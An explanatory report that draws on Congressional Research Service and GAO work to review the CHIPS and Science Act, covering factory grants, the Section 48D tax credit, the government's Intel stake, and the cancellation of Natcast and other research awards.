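# Congressional Research Service reports on the CHIPS and Science Act and semiconductor supply chains

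## What did the CHIPS Act set out to do, and what has CRS written about it?

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed on August 9, 2022, subsidizes the manufacture of semiconductors, or chips, in the United States. Its chip provisions put $52.7 billion into factories, research and training, and created a tax credit for companies that build chip factories in the country. Lawmakers wanted to rebuild an industry that the United States had pioneered and then largely ceded to East Asia. They also feared that a war, natural disaster or trade dispute there would cut off chips that American manufacturers and the armed forces depend on.

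The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has followed the law in a series of reports. CRS is the nonpartisan research staff that the members and committees of Congress share. It works only at their direction, though anyone may read and reprint its reports. Six of them matter most here:

- R47523 (April 2023): Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, explain the law's provisions and the first steps of the Department of Commerce, which runs the main programs.
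- R47558 (September 2023): Sutter, Sargent and Singh (2023), in *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act*, compare other governments' subsidies.
- R48642 (2025): export controls, the rules on which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China.
- R49031 (July 2026): the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) covers the status of the subsidized factories.
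- IF12958 (August 2026): mature-node chips, which manufacturers make on older, established processes.
- IF10256 (November 2026): Taiwan, the main source of the most advanced chips.

Congressional Research Service (CRS) analysts serve lawmakers of both parties, who disagree about industrial policy, so they present options without recommending one, usually with the phrase "Congress may consider". On mature-node chips, for example, CRS listed two ways to support more production, new appropriations or a longer-lasting tax credit, and noted that both would cost money. It added that Congress might instead prioritize advanced chips or give the industry no further public resources. The analysts also rely heavily on public records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, can examine agency documents that are not public, so its audits are a useful check on the CRS account.

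### How a chip is made

Making a chip involves design, fabrication and packaging, often in different countries. Designers lay out circuits with specialized software and license ready-made blocks of circuitry to save time. A factory, known as a fab, then builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that typically holds hundreds of chips. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and etches the pattern into the surface. Other steps add materials, clean and smooth the wafer, and treat it with heat. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips, tests them, and encloses each one with the connections it needs to work in a device. Sargent and colleagues cite an industry estimate that a chip can cross national borders up to 70 times during production.

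Packaging was long the low-value part of the business, and US companies began moving it offshore in the 1960s. Advanced packaging joins several chips closely, sometimes by stacking them, so that they work as one. It is more lucrative, and Sargent and colleagues thought it a more plausible candidate than ordinary packaging for return to the United States.

Until the 1980s a single company usually did most or all of this work. As fabs grew more expensive, many American firms gave up manufacturing and became "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Samsung, of South Korea, makes chips both for itself and for other companies. Because design and manufacturing are often done by different companies, the United States can lead the industry commercially and still depend on factories abroad. In 2022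 four of the world's ten largest chip vendors by revenue were American companies with no fabs of their own: Qualcomm, Broadcom, AMD and Apple.

The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations called process nodes, which it names in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter. The number was once the size of a part of the transistor, the tiny switch from which circuits are built. For advanced chips it is now a marketing label, though a smaller number still generally means a more capable process. In its 2023 funding rules, Commerce classified logic chips, which process data, as leading-edge at 5 nm or smaller, current-generation between 5 and 28 nm, and mature above 28 nm. Other measures apply to memory chips, such as how many layers of memory cells a manufacturer can stack. The industry has no standard definition of "mature", but the law's restrictions on China depend on the 28 nm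 line.

### Why the US share fell

The United States had about 37% of the world's chip fabrication capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022. The Congressional Research Service takes these figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that has pressed Congress for support. In 2023, Sargent and colleagues had reported nearly the same decline, from 36% in 1990 to 10% in 2020.

They give four main reasons. Other governments subsidized building and running fabs. Operating costs were lower abroad. American companies that went fabless sent their production to foreign foundries. And manufacturers liked to be near the electronics industry, which had clustered in East Asia. Sutter and colleagues add that international trade agreements cut tariffs on chips and electronics, which made it cheaper to move wafers between countries from one production stage to the next.

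The 10% is the share of world capacity located in the United States, whoever owns it. In 2020, companies headquartered in the United States owned 22% of world capacity, more than those of any other country, compared with 20% for South Korean firms and 19% for Taiwanese firms. If the two measures are comparable, American companies kept more than half of their capacity overseas. The 10% also combines old and new technology, so it understates the gap in advanced manufacturing. Sargent and colleagues found that none of the most advanced manufacturing capacity was in the United States as of April 2023.

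The COVID-19 pandemic turned a slow decline into a political problem. Carmakers cut their chip orders early on because they expected weak sales. When they tried to restore those orders, consumer electronics makers were already paying a premium for the capacity, and car and medical equipment makers had to scale back production. Defense officials had a narrower worry, which was that the Pentagon had relied on a single US-based foundry for secure leading-edge chips for more than a decade.

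In its 2022 strategy, Commerce began with the cost gap between an American fab and the same fab elsewhere, which it attributed to differences in subsidies, construction times and running costs. Public money can narrow that gap directly, but it can do less about the pull of customers and suppliers already in East Asia.

### What other governments pay

Sutter and colleagues consider the nearly $53 billion large by US standards but small compared with the combined support that other governments offer. It is also small compared with private spending. In a 2021 survey by South Korea's semiconductor association, 153 companies reported commitments of $450 billion in that country alone through 2030.

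Governments support chipmakers in such different ways that they can't be ranked exactly. According to a 2021 US government analysis, Taiwan's support covers 50% of land costs, 45% of construction and facilities and 25% of production, as well as research money and tax breaks. South Korean and Singaporean subsidies cut the cost of owning a fab by 25% to 30%. In 2023 South Korea also approved tax credits of up to 15% for large companies and up to 25% for small ones, with a further 10% for additional investment that year. Japan set aside $6.8 billion in November 2021, including about $3 billion for one TSMC plant making chips at 22 to 28 nm. India offers to pay half the cost of a fab at any node.

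The European Chips Act of 2023 is supposed to mobilize $46.7 billion in combined public and private money, but the agreement commits $3.6 billion to its central initiative. The European Union also revived a goal of 20% of the world market, after missing a similar target it set in 2013 for 2020.

China's figure calls for the most caution. Sutter and colleagues put its government outlays at "an estimated $322 billion to date", but that number is better read as a total of announcements. According to their footnote, it combines about $150 billion from a first round of state funding, $29 billion from a second fund, and $143 billion that the government was reportedly planning in December 2022. A later press report suggested that the $143 billion plan might be on hold. Five months earlier, the same three analysts had counted about $150 billion as spent and another $145 billion as under consideration.

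China's spending had not yet made it self-sufficient in chips. Factories in China met 16.7% of the country's chip demand in 2021, against an official goal of 70% by 2025. Chinese firms supplied only about 6.6% of demand, and foreign-owned plants in China supplied the rest of the 16.7%. Sutter and colleagues nonetheless thought that China was catching up quickly, largely because of state funding. They also saw a risk that governments trying to outspend one another could pay for more factories than the market needs. Several of the foreign programs they describe were partly a response to the American one.

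### The law and its money

Congress created the chip program in one law and funded it in another. An authorization sets up a program and its terms, but an agency cannot spend anything until Congress also passes an appropriation. The defense act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, authorized the program. That April, The Japan Times (2021) reported that the program still had no funding and that Biden had called for as much as $50 billion. The appropriation became law in August 2022.

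| Fund | Agency | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS for America Fund, manufacturing | Commerce | $39.0 billion | Building, expanding and equipping factories |
| CHIPS for America Fund, research | Commerce | $11.0 billion | A national semiconductor center, a packaging program and related research |
| CHIPS for America Defense Fund | Defense | $2.0 billion | A network for prototyping new chips, and training |
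| International Technology Security and Innovation Fund | State | $0.5 billion | Work with foreign governments on supply chains and secure telecommunications |
| Workforce and Education Fund | National Science Foundation | $0.2 billion | Training for the chip industry |
| Total | | $52.7 billion | |

Of the $39 billion for manufacturing, Congress reserved $2 billion for mature chips. Commerce may use up to $6 billion more to support up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, because the budget has to cover only the expected cost of lending, which is much less than the amount lent. Up to 2% of the manufacturing and research money can go to administration and oversight. The last annual installment for factories was for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, but Commerce can still spend what remains.

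Congress left Commerce wide discretion over who gets the money, but directed it to favor projects that fill gaps in the domestic supply chain across a range of process nodes and that secure chips for national security and critical industries. No project may receive more than $3 billion unless the president certifies to Congress that a larger sum is necessary. In 2023 Commerce expected grants to cover 5% to 15% of a project's cost, and its total support, including loans, to stay below 35% of capital spending.

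### What recipients may not do

A company that takes the money accepts ten years of limits on its factories in China and other "countries of concern". Sargent and colleagues describe these limits inconsistently, writing in one passage that recipients may not expand production at nodes below 28 nm and in another that the restriction applies to "legacy" chips of 28 nm and larger. The final rule that Commerce issued on September 22, 2023, as Sutter and colleagues summarize it, does limit the expansion and new construction of legacy plants. It also bars new cleanroom space or production lines that would raise a facility's capacity by more than 10%. Plants already under construction count as existing ones. Recipients also may not start joint research or technology licensing with certain foreign entities if the technology raises national security concerns. Commerce can demand the award back for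 a violation.

Sutter and colleagues doubt that 28 nm is the right place for the line. China's government treats 28 nm as advanced and rewards it with a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax, and 28 nm chips go into electric vehicles, 5G equipment and sensors. In a 2022 conversation, company experts told CRS that about 80% of the technology at one node carries over to the next, so skill at 28 nm could help Chinese firms move to more advanced nodes. A footnote in the same report weakens that estimate. After 28 nm, the top manufacturers switched to three-dimensional transistors, which substantially changed the process and raised costs, so the step just beyond the line may be one of the harder ones.

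Congress also barred companies from using award money to buy back their own shares or pay dividends. This restriction is looser than the one on China, which also covers expansion a company funds with its own money. A grant that pays for a factory can still free other cash for shareholders. Companies with awards above $150 million must share part of any unexpectedly high returns with the government.

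### The Section 48D tax credit

For many projects, the tax credit is worth more than the grant. Section 48D of the tax code gives a company a credit equal to a fixed percentage of what it invests in buildings and equipment for a US factory that makes chips or chipmaking machines. The Internal Revenue Service administers the credit, and companies don't have to compete for it or negotiate milestones, as they do for a grant. The 2022 act set the rate at 25%, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that the higher rate applies to property that enters service after December 31, 2025.

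A company with $10 billion of qualifying investment in a fab would earn a credit of $3.5 billion at the 35% rate, compared with $2.5 billion at the old 25% rate. A 10% grant, the middle of the range that Commerce expected, would provide $1 billion.

The credit sits outside the $52.7 billion and has no fixed ceiling, so its cost depends on how much companies build. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected it to reduce federal revenue by $24.5 billion through fiscal 2027, which implies about $98 billion of qualifying investment at the original 25% rate. Companies have since announced plans worth more than $825 billion, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Not all of that will qualify or get built, and much of it would come after 2027. Even so, the credit will probably cost far more than the original estimate, since it now covers 35% of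 qualifying investment.

To qualify for the credit, a company must begin construction by December 31, 2026. It can finish later, so a fab that breaks ground in December 2026 and opens in 2030 still qualifies. Congress did not change this deadline when it raised the rate.

Pressure to extend the credit's deadline grew during 2026. In July, SEMI (2026), a trade association for chip manufacturers and their suppliers, warned that a lapse would threaten billions of dollars in planned investment, and asked Congress to expand the credit to cover materials and chip design. Its members would gain from both a longer credit and a broader one. On August 5, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee, Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, jointly called for an extension. On November 19, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S.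 5809, which would keep the credit open for another five years. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Cornyn presented the bill as a way to outcompete China. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants to extend the credit to 2032, a year longer than the bill would. He argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes building there affordable.

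On the other side, in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) urges Congress to let the credit expire on schedule, arguing that it subsidizes data centers. 박 reported that, as of November 27, 2026, S. 5809 had gone to the Senate Finance Committee and the December 31 deadline still stood.

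## What has Commerce done with the money for chip factories?

Commerce opened the $39 billion factory program to applicants in February 2023, six months after the law passed. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) reports that companies had submitted 692 statements of intent, 167 pre-applications and 92 full applications by the June 2024 deadline.

### From application to payment

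Commerce officials judged each application on six criteria. According to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025), they gave the most weight to economic and national security, including whether a project would make chips that now come mainly from Asia. The other five criteria were the company's customers, its finances, its technical readiness, its plans for workers, and the wider benefits to the community.

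When an application looked likely to succeed, Commerce signed a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms with the company. Commerce then examined the proposal in detail, negotiated a contract and announced a final award. It signed its first preliminary memorandum in December 2023 and made its first final award, to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, in September 2024. The next 18 companies received final awards between November 15, 2024, and January 17, 2025, after the presidential election and before the new administration took office.

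Officials set each award by estimating how much public money, on top of the Section 48D credit and state and local incentives, would make the project profitable enough for the company to go ahead. The awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of a project's expected capital cost, with a median of 14.2%. The profit-sharing rule for large awards discourages companies from understating their future profits to win a bigger grant. Commerce negotiated such terms for 27 of the first 40 projects, with a median government share of 22%, but it doesn't expect to collect because the profit thresholds are far above the forecasts.

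Companies pay the construction bills themselves, and Commerce reimburses them as they reach milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. A company can miss a milestone's target date without penalty, but it loses the payment if it misses the final due date. Commerce may also demand its money back if the company hasn't finished the whole project by the project's clawback date.

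### Two counts of the awards

The Congressional Research Service reported that by January 31, 2025, Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding for 40 projects, and had lent two of the companies $5.5 billion. The number of projects is probably slightly too high for that date, because GAO also counted 40 as of July 2025 and dated two of those to June.

Most of the money went to a few companies. These are the awards as of July 2025, including an extra $275 million that Micron, a US memory-chip maker, received that June:

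| Company | Projects | Direct funding | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 6 | $7.9 billion | None |
| TSMC | 3 | $6.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Micron | 5 | $6.4 billion | None |
| Samsung | 4 | $4.7 billion | None |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | $1.6 billion | None |
| GlobalFoundries | 3 | $1.6 billion | None |
| 13 other companies | 16 | $2.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | 40 | $30.9 billion | $5.5 billion |

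By July 15, 2026, the totals had grown to 24 companies, 49 projects and about $31.7 billion in direct funding, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). The five new recipients share $765 million, about 70% of which is for mining, metals and magnets. The largest of them, USA Rare Earth, has five projects in Texas, Oklahoma and South Carolina. Two of the five, Bosch and Powerex, make or package power semiconductors, which control the flow of electricity in equipment.

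The Congressional Research Service listed Bosch and Powerex among 12 companies that had signed preliminary memorandums but had no final award as of June 10, 2026. GAO does not date Commerce's awards to the two companies, so Commerce may have made them in the five weeks between the two counts. In July, ten companies were still waiting for a combined $1.3 billion, more than half of it for Wolfspeed.

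The CRS and GAO accounts differ more on how many awards Commerce has changed, and timing can't explain that gap. CRS, using public records, identified changes to only a few awards, chiefly those of Intel and Micron, and found no award that Commerce had publicly cut or withdrawn. GAO, which had access to the contracts, found that Commerce had amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. The amendments changed workforce terms for nine companies, and some removed requirements to provide childcare. Two companies changed milestone dates, and one moved its project to another site in the same state. Commerce also dropped profit-sharing for two projects and revised it for a third. One company besides Intel gave the government a warrant, a right to buy its shares later at a fixed price.

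### The "4% or less" test

On March 4, 2025, soon after taking office, President Donald Trump urged Congress to get rid of the act and use the leftover money to reduce the debt. He argued that tariffs were a better way to attract factories. On March 31, he created an office within Commerce, the US Investment Accelerator, to run the program and negotiate better deals.

That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's total value was more appropriate. The original awards all exceeded that share, and the lowest that GAO found was 4.6%.

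A company can meet the test by accepting a smaller award or by promising to invest more. TSMC's $6.565 billion in direct funding was 10.1% of the $65 billion it originally planned to invest. In March 2025 the company added $100 billion to its plans, so the same grant was just under 4% of the new $165 billion total. This was three months before Lutnick's testimony, so he may have based the test on a deal he already had. Micron raised its planned investment to $200 billion in June 2025, which brought its award down to 3.2% of that total, even with the extra $275 million.

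Samsung is much further from the target. Its award of about $4.7 billion is 12.8% of the $37 billion it expected to invest in Texas. To reach 4%, it would have to raise its investment to about $119 billion or give up about $3.3 billion of the award. As of July 2026, it had announced neither, according to CRS, and no company had publicly agreed to take less money.

The percentage is a poor measure of value for taxpayers. It falls as soon as a company announces a bigger plan, before any construction. It also leaves out the Section 48D credit, which would be worth $35 billion on TSMC's additional $100 billion if all of that investment qualified. The public gains only if companies build what they have promised and would not have built it without the subsidies.

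### The Intel stake

In November 2024, Commerce awarded Intel $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. By August 2025, it still owed the company $5.7 billion of that. Intel was also due $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to secure advanced chips for the military. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would receive shares in exchange for these two sums, $8.9 billion in all. The government got 9.9% of the company, enough to become its largest shareholder. It can also buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%.

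Commerce also removed the milestones that Intel had not yet reached. Under the new terms, Intel's projects count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. GAO reports that Commerce found Intel had already spent that much, so all six projects counted as complete at once. They include the Ohio fab, which Intel does not plan to open until 2030. Intel no longer has to report its progress on the old milestones.

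So far the shares have been a profitable but volatile investment. They were worth $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, about five times the $8.9 billion the government paid. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) puts their value at about $61 billion on June 22 and about $24 billion on November 6. Even the lowest of these figures is well above what the government paid, and it had already promised that money to Intel without asking for shares. But any profit is unrealized until the government sells.

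Supporters see benefits besides profit. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling its manufacturing business, and some analysts hope Intel can become a "national champion" in advanced chips. Erten and colleagues note that a public share of the gains can offset the cost of subsidies and may deter companies from seeking money they don't need.

Erten and colleagues also see a fairness problem, because the administration demanded a stake from Intel but not from other companies with CHIPS awards. GlobalFoundries, for example, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no equity in it. They suggest that loans combined with warrants might be a better way for the government to share the gains while avoiding some of the problems of ownership. Commerce has since made equity a more regular condition. USA Rare Earth gave shares worth $277 million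 for a grant of the same size, and Commerce has also asked for equity in return for research awards.

Many of the objections come from the political right. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the act, said it was never intended to let the government take a major stake in Intel (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Lincicome (2026) of the Cato Institute objects in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that one stake has grown into a large and risky portfolio. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and Commerce, and filings in his case suggest that officials told Intel the stake was not negotiable (TechSpot, 2026, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*). Intel warned investors in 2025 that the courts, Congress or the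 administration could void the deal.

Intel's share price can't settle this dispute, because Congress created the program to get factories built. Commerce gave up its main way of holding Intel to its plans, and as a shareholder, the government might profit if Intel canceled a factory that lacked customers.

### What Commerce has paid

By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the $31.2 billion in direct funding it had awarded. These GAO figures include the full $7.865 billion for Intel. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22%.

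Intel also accounts for most of the recent increase in payments. Commerce had paid out $6 billion by July 2025 and paid another $7.1 billion over the next nine months. About $5.7 billion of that was the balance of Intel's award, and all the other companies together received roughly $1.4 billion.

A low share does not by itself indicate failure, because the original schedules run to 2033 and companies receive most of the money only as they build. Excluding Intel, companies had completed 24 milestones by April 2026 and had 125 still in progress. They met every final due date, but they completed only about half of the 24 by their target dates, and nine of the unfinished milestones were already past their target dates.

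In June 2025, Commerce certified the first project as complete, a TSMC fab in Phoenix with a $2.9 billion award. TSMC had started building it before the act became law, so the award can't have prompted the decision to break ground unless TSMC was already counting on a subsidy. The award may still have helped keep the project going or attract later ones.

### Why projects ran late

CRS identified four main reasons companies changed their schedules, relying largely on company statements and press reports. Some companies gave more than one reason.

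In November 2021, Samsung said it would build a fab in Taylor, Texas, and start production in 2024. In December 2023, when it still had no preliminary agreement with Commerce, it moved full-scale production to 2025. Industry media reported that Samsung was pressing the government to release money faster. But Commerce reimburses companies only after they reach milestones, so a quicker award would have made the funding more certain without providing cash right away. Samsung was also negotiating with Commerce at the time, which gave it a reason to blame the delay on the government.

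**Labor.** In July 2023 TSMC delayed production at its first Phoenix fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled at installing chipmaking equipment. It planned to bring in workers from Taiwan, but a council of Arizona construction unions objected. The two sides reached an agreement that December. TSMC reportedly promised to support a training program, and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

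A grant can lower the cost of a factory, but it doesn't provide customers. In February 2025, Intel moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing business needs and market demand. That July, it said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Intel was still building the fab as of June 2026.

**Environmental review.** Micron plans to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands for its fab in Clay, New York. It reportedly pushed back the schedule after federal officials commented on its plans to limit the damage. In 2024, Congress exempted certain CHIPS projects from one kind of environmental review, but the exemption does not cover the federal permit Micron needs to fill the wetlands. Opponents sued after the project began in January 2026.

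The delay in New York probably has causes besides environmental review. When Micron moved the opening from 2028 to late 2030, it said it had based the new date on how long other fabs had taken, and the county government blamed shortages of labor and supplies. GAO describes an unnamed company that delayed two projects by two years so that it could add another elsewhere and finish that one sooner. The description fits Micron, and if it is Micron, the company delayed the New York project partly to build elsewhere first.

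### Hiring before the law passed

Companies may have responded to the subsidies long before they received them. As evidence, CRS cites a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Erten and colleagues. The economists used county employment records from 2015 to early 2025 to compare counties that stood to benefit with similar counties that did not. They compared how chip employment changed in the two groups after June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill. This method, called difference-in-differences, isolates the effect of the policy only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

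NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026) summarizes two comparisons of chip employment across counties. In the first, 149 counties with chip facilities gained 110 chip jobs per county relative to 752 counties that had other high-tech jobs but no chip production. In the second, 83 counties with fabs gained 180 per county relative to 66 that had only other kinds of chip facility. Multiplied by the number of counties, these gains come to about 16,400 and 14,900 jobs nationwide. Most of the hiring took place between June 2021 and August 2022, before the act became law and more than two years before most companies had final awards.

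Two economists who commented on the published study doubted how much of this the act had caused. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich noted that the comparison counties had almost no chip jobs to begin with, fewer than 3,000 in total, so the method measures little more than the growth of the US chip industry. That growth coincided with a worldwide chip shortage, and German chip employment followed a similar path once he removed jumps caused by changes in how officials classified factories. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already severe in late 2020, months before the hiring began, and that US chip stocks jumped the day after the bill's introduction in May 2021.

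Pinelopi Goldberg pointed out that national chip employment had lost almost all of its gains by February 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel. She concluded that the study captures companies' expectations of growth, not the effect of the awards. Chodorow-Reich allowed that the shortage may have created the need for more capacity and the promised subsidies may have drawn some of it to the United States. That explanation seems the most plausible, but the county data can't show how much each contributed.

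### The options CRS sets out

Congress could require Commerce to report more often on its negotiations and reviews. CRS warns that this would burden NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the program, whose staff fell from 3,894 in 2024 to 3,203 in 2026. Even so, this is the best supported of CRS's options, because CRS could not establish from public records which companies had final awards, or that Commerce had amended most of the existing ones. Commerce already has this information and could publish award dates and revised schedules without disclosing the confidential terms of its equity deals.

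Another option is to judge applicants on fewer criteria, which could speed up decisions but might weaken accountability and sideline other goals, such as opportunities for small businesses. Chodorow-Reich also thought that requirements on childcare and recruitment had probably slowed the program. The change would come late, because by July 2026 Commerce had awarded 89% of the $35.5 billion available for factories outside Secure Enclave, leaving about $3.8 billion. New criteria would matter much more if Congress added money to the program. Commerce had also dropped the separate "broader impacts" criterion from its competition for materials and equipment makers by then, and now asks whether a project needs the subsidy to be viable in the United States.

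CRS cites an industry forecast that 67,000 of the chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030 could go unfilled. It suggests that Congress examine the results of workforce training so far, support state programs, or pay for training in building advanced factories. There are few results to examine yet, because only four of the thirteen companies promised a total of $296 million for training had received any of it by April 2026. Those four had received $11.2 million. Training for construction and installation would address the shortage that delayed TSMC's first fab, though new programs may come too late for the factories already under construction.

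## What happened to the research programs?

Congress gave Commerce $11 billion for chip research alongside the $39 billion for factories. By mid-2026, Commerce had canceled most of the research awards it had made and had spent about 5% of the money.

### What Congress wanted

Sargent and colleagues described four research programs in April 2023. Commerce called the largest, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the "focal point" of the research money. Congress wanted it to be a consortium of companies and public agencies that would do research, build prototypes, invest in start-ups and train workers. One of its tasks was to close the "lab-to-fab" gap. Universities and small companies can often design a new chip but struggle to get it made, because manufacturing is expensive and they compete with much larger customers for space in a fab.

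The National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program had a narrower purpose, which was to build up advanced packaging in the United States, where there was little or no capacity. Officials hoped to skip ahead to newer techniques such as chiplets, small chips that each do part of a larger chip's work. Congress also authorized up to three institutes to work on packaging, training courses and automated maintenance of chipmaking machines. The fourth program paid for NIST's own research in metrology, the science of measurement, which manufacturers use to find defects in ever smaller parts.

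For the first year, Congress set aside $2 billion for the center, $2.5 billion for packaging, and $500 million for the institutes and related research. It did not divide the other $6 billion among the programs, so Commerce was largely free to decide how to split it.

Sargent and colleagues suggested that Congress consider who should govern the center and whether start-ups, universities and small businesses would get access to prototyping. They also asked how the programs would fit with similar work at the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and whether companies would invest enough of their own money to keep the center going. At the time, Commerce expected the center to be an independent body with its own board, and CRS asked whether that was a good structure. Two years later, the Justice Department concluded that the structure was illegal.

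### The end of Natcast

That independent body was Natcast, a nonprofit. In April 2023, NIST began recruiting a committee to choose its board. Between November 2023 and January 2025, Commerce awarded Natcast $7.4 billion to run the center, two-thirds of the research appropriation.

GAO found that Natcast had registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members and was planning three facilities. It had awarded $825 million to NY Creates, another nonprofit, for the first, a research site for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. The second, in Arizona, would build prototypes, and the third would help members design chips.

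In August 2025, Commerce sent Natcast a letter declaring the agreement void. Commerce relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars an agency from creating a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorizes it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded in an opinion dated September 2 that the CHIPS Act did not authorize a private corporation to oversee the center, that Commerce had established one anyway, and that Natcast was acting as an agency.

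The same office had previously told Commerce that Natcast was lawful, but now said its earlier reasoning contained errors. Congress could presumably answer the objection by authorizing such a corporation, since the ban exempts corporations that Congress authorizes.

Natcast laid off its whole staff and closed in September 2025, and its awards to other organizations ended with it. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases.

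The legal opinion explains why Commerce dropped Natcast, but not why Commerce also dropped the facilities, which it could perhaps have funded directly. Officials told GAO that they had changed their approach to the center to match the administration's priorities.

### Packaging, digital twins and measurement

In January 2025, Commerce made three packaging awards of $100 million each. Two were for developing new substrates, the bases that hold chips and connect them. Absolics would use glass and Applied Materials would use silicon. Arizona State University would work on a method of packaging chips while they are still in wafer form.

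That May, Commerce began considering changes to the awards. One recipient had received about $11.3 million for milestones it completed through April 2025. It reached further milestones, but Commerce did not pay for them, and the recipient stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated a second award in April 2026 before paying anything, and the third recipient had not received any money either. As of July 15, 2026, officials were still deciding whether to amend or cancel the two remaining awards. GAO does not identify which recipient was which.

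Commerce made only one institute award, $285 million in January 2025 to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, a nonprofit. The institute was to develop digital twins, virtual copies of production lines used to test changes before making them on real equipment. The corporation estimated that the technology could cut development and manufacturing costs by more than 35%. It signed up more than 100 members and planned seven regional hubs. Commerce ended the award in December 2025, telling GAO that it did not fit the administration's priorities, and the institute closed two months later. The cancellation broke no statutory requirement because Congress had allowed Commerce to create institutes but had not required it to.

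NIST's own research continued. The agency started 65 projects between September 2023 and July 2025, and 64 were still running in May 2026. One is developing reference samples of high-purity solids, and another is developing 3D imaging of features beneath a chip's surface. Together the projects had produced or were preparing 91 publications and 25 new standards. NIST had also given small businesses 17 research awards totaling $4.8 million. But in November 2025 it closed a forum it had set up to share measurement research with industry.

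GAO puts the canceled awards at $7.8 billion and total spending at $506.8 million. About $347 million of the spending went to NIST's internal projects and $79 million to administration. Outside recipients whose awards were still in place had received $16.1 million, which matches the payments to the one packaging recipient plus the small-business awards. The spending total appears to leave out $17.3 million that Commerce paid for the digital-twin institute, but including it would barely change the 5% figure.

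### Awards in exchange for equity

In September 2025, Commerce opened a new call for research proposals, with particular interest in artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. Companies may have to give the government shares, warrants, royalties or rights to intellectual property in return for awards. Commerce described the call as its main way of making awards for the center, the packaging program and an institute, but GAO found that the call includes no request for projects related to any of them.

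The first three awards under the new approach, made in May and June 2026, totaled $900 million. Commerce gave xLight $150 million, through a separate competition, to develop a particle accelerator as a light source for EUV lithography. I-Pulse received $250 million for silicon-carbide chips that can survive harsh conditions. SandboxAQ received $500 million to use AI to find new chipmaking materials. Its work will also cover batteries and magnets made without rare earths, according to *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D* (Jamison, 2026). All three companies agreed to give the government equity.

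Commerce had also signed nine preliminary agreements with quantum computing companies, worth about $2 billion. It has made several more announcements since GAO finished its count in mid-July:

| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Maximum amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 | GlobalFoundries, Kepler, Multibeam and four others | $874 million | Letters of intent |
| September 8 | GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum | $775 million | Final |
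| October 22 | Four companies making chips for energy systems | $389 million | Letters of intent |
| November 13 | Atom Computing | $100 million | Final |
| November 24 | Diraq | $38 million | Final |

The July group of awards comes closest to the original programs. TMTPost's *美国将向7家科技公司提供8.74亿美元研发资金，并取得其少数股权*, a Chinese news item, lists the amount for each company. GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million to connect chips with light, Kepler $245 million to develop a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam $140 million for advanced packaging. Multibeam's award would be larger than any of the three packaging awards that Commerce canceled or stalled. It still depends on further review, and the government would take a minority stake that doesn't give it control.

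The September awards, all for quantum computing, also come with equity, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*. GlobalFoundries will receive its $375 million only as it meets milestones over five years, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026). The later entries come from three 2026 NIST announcements: *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies*, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* and *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*.

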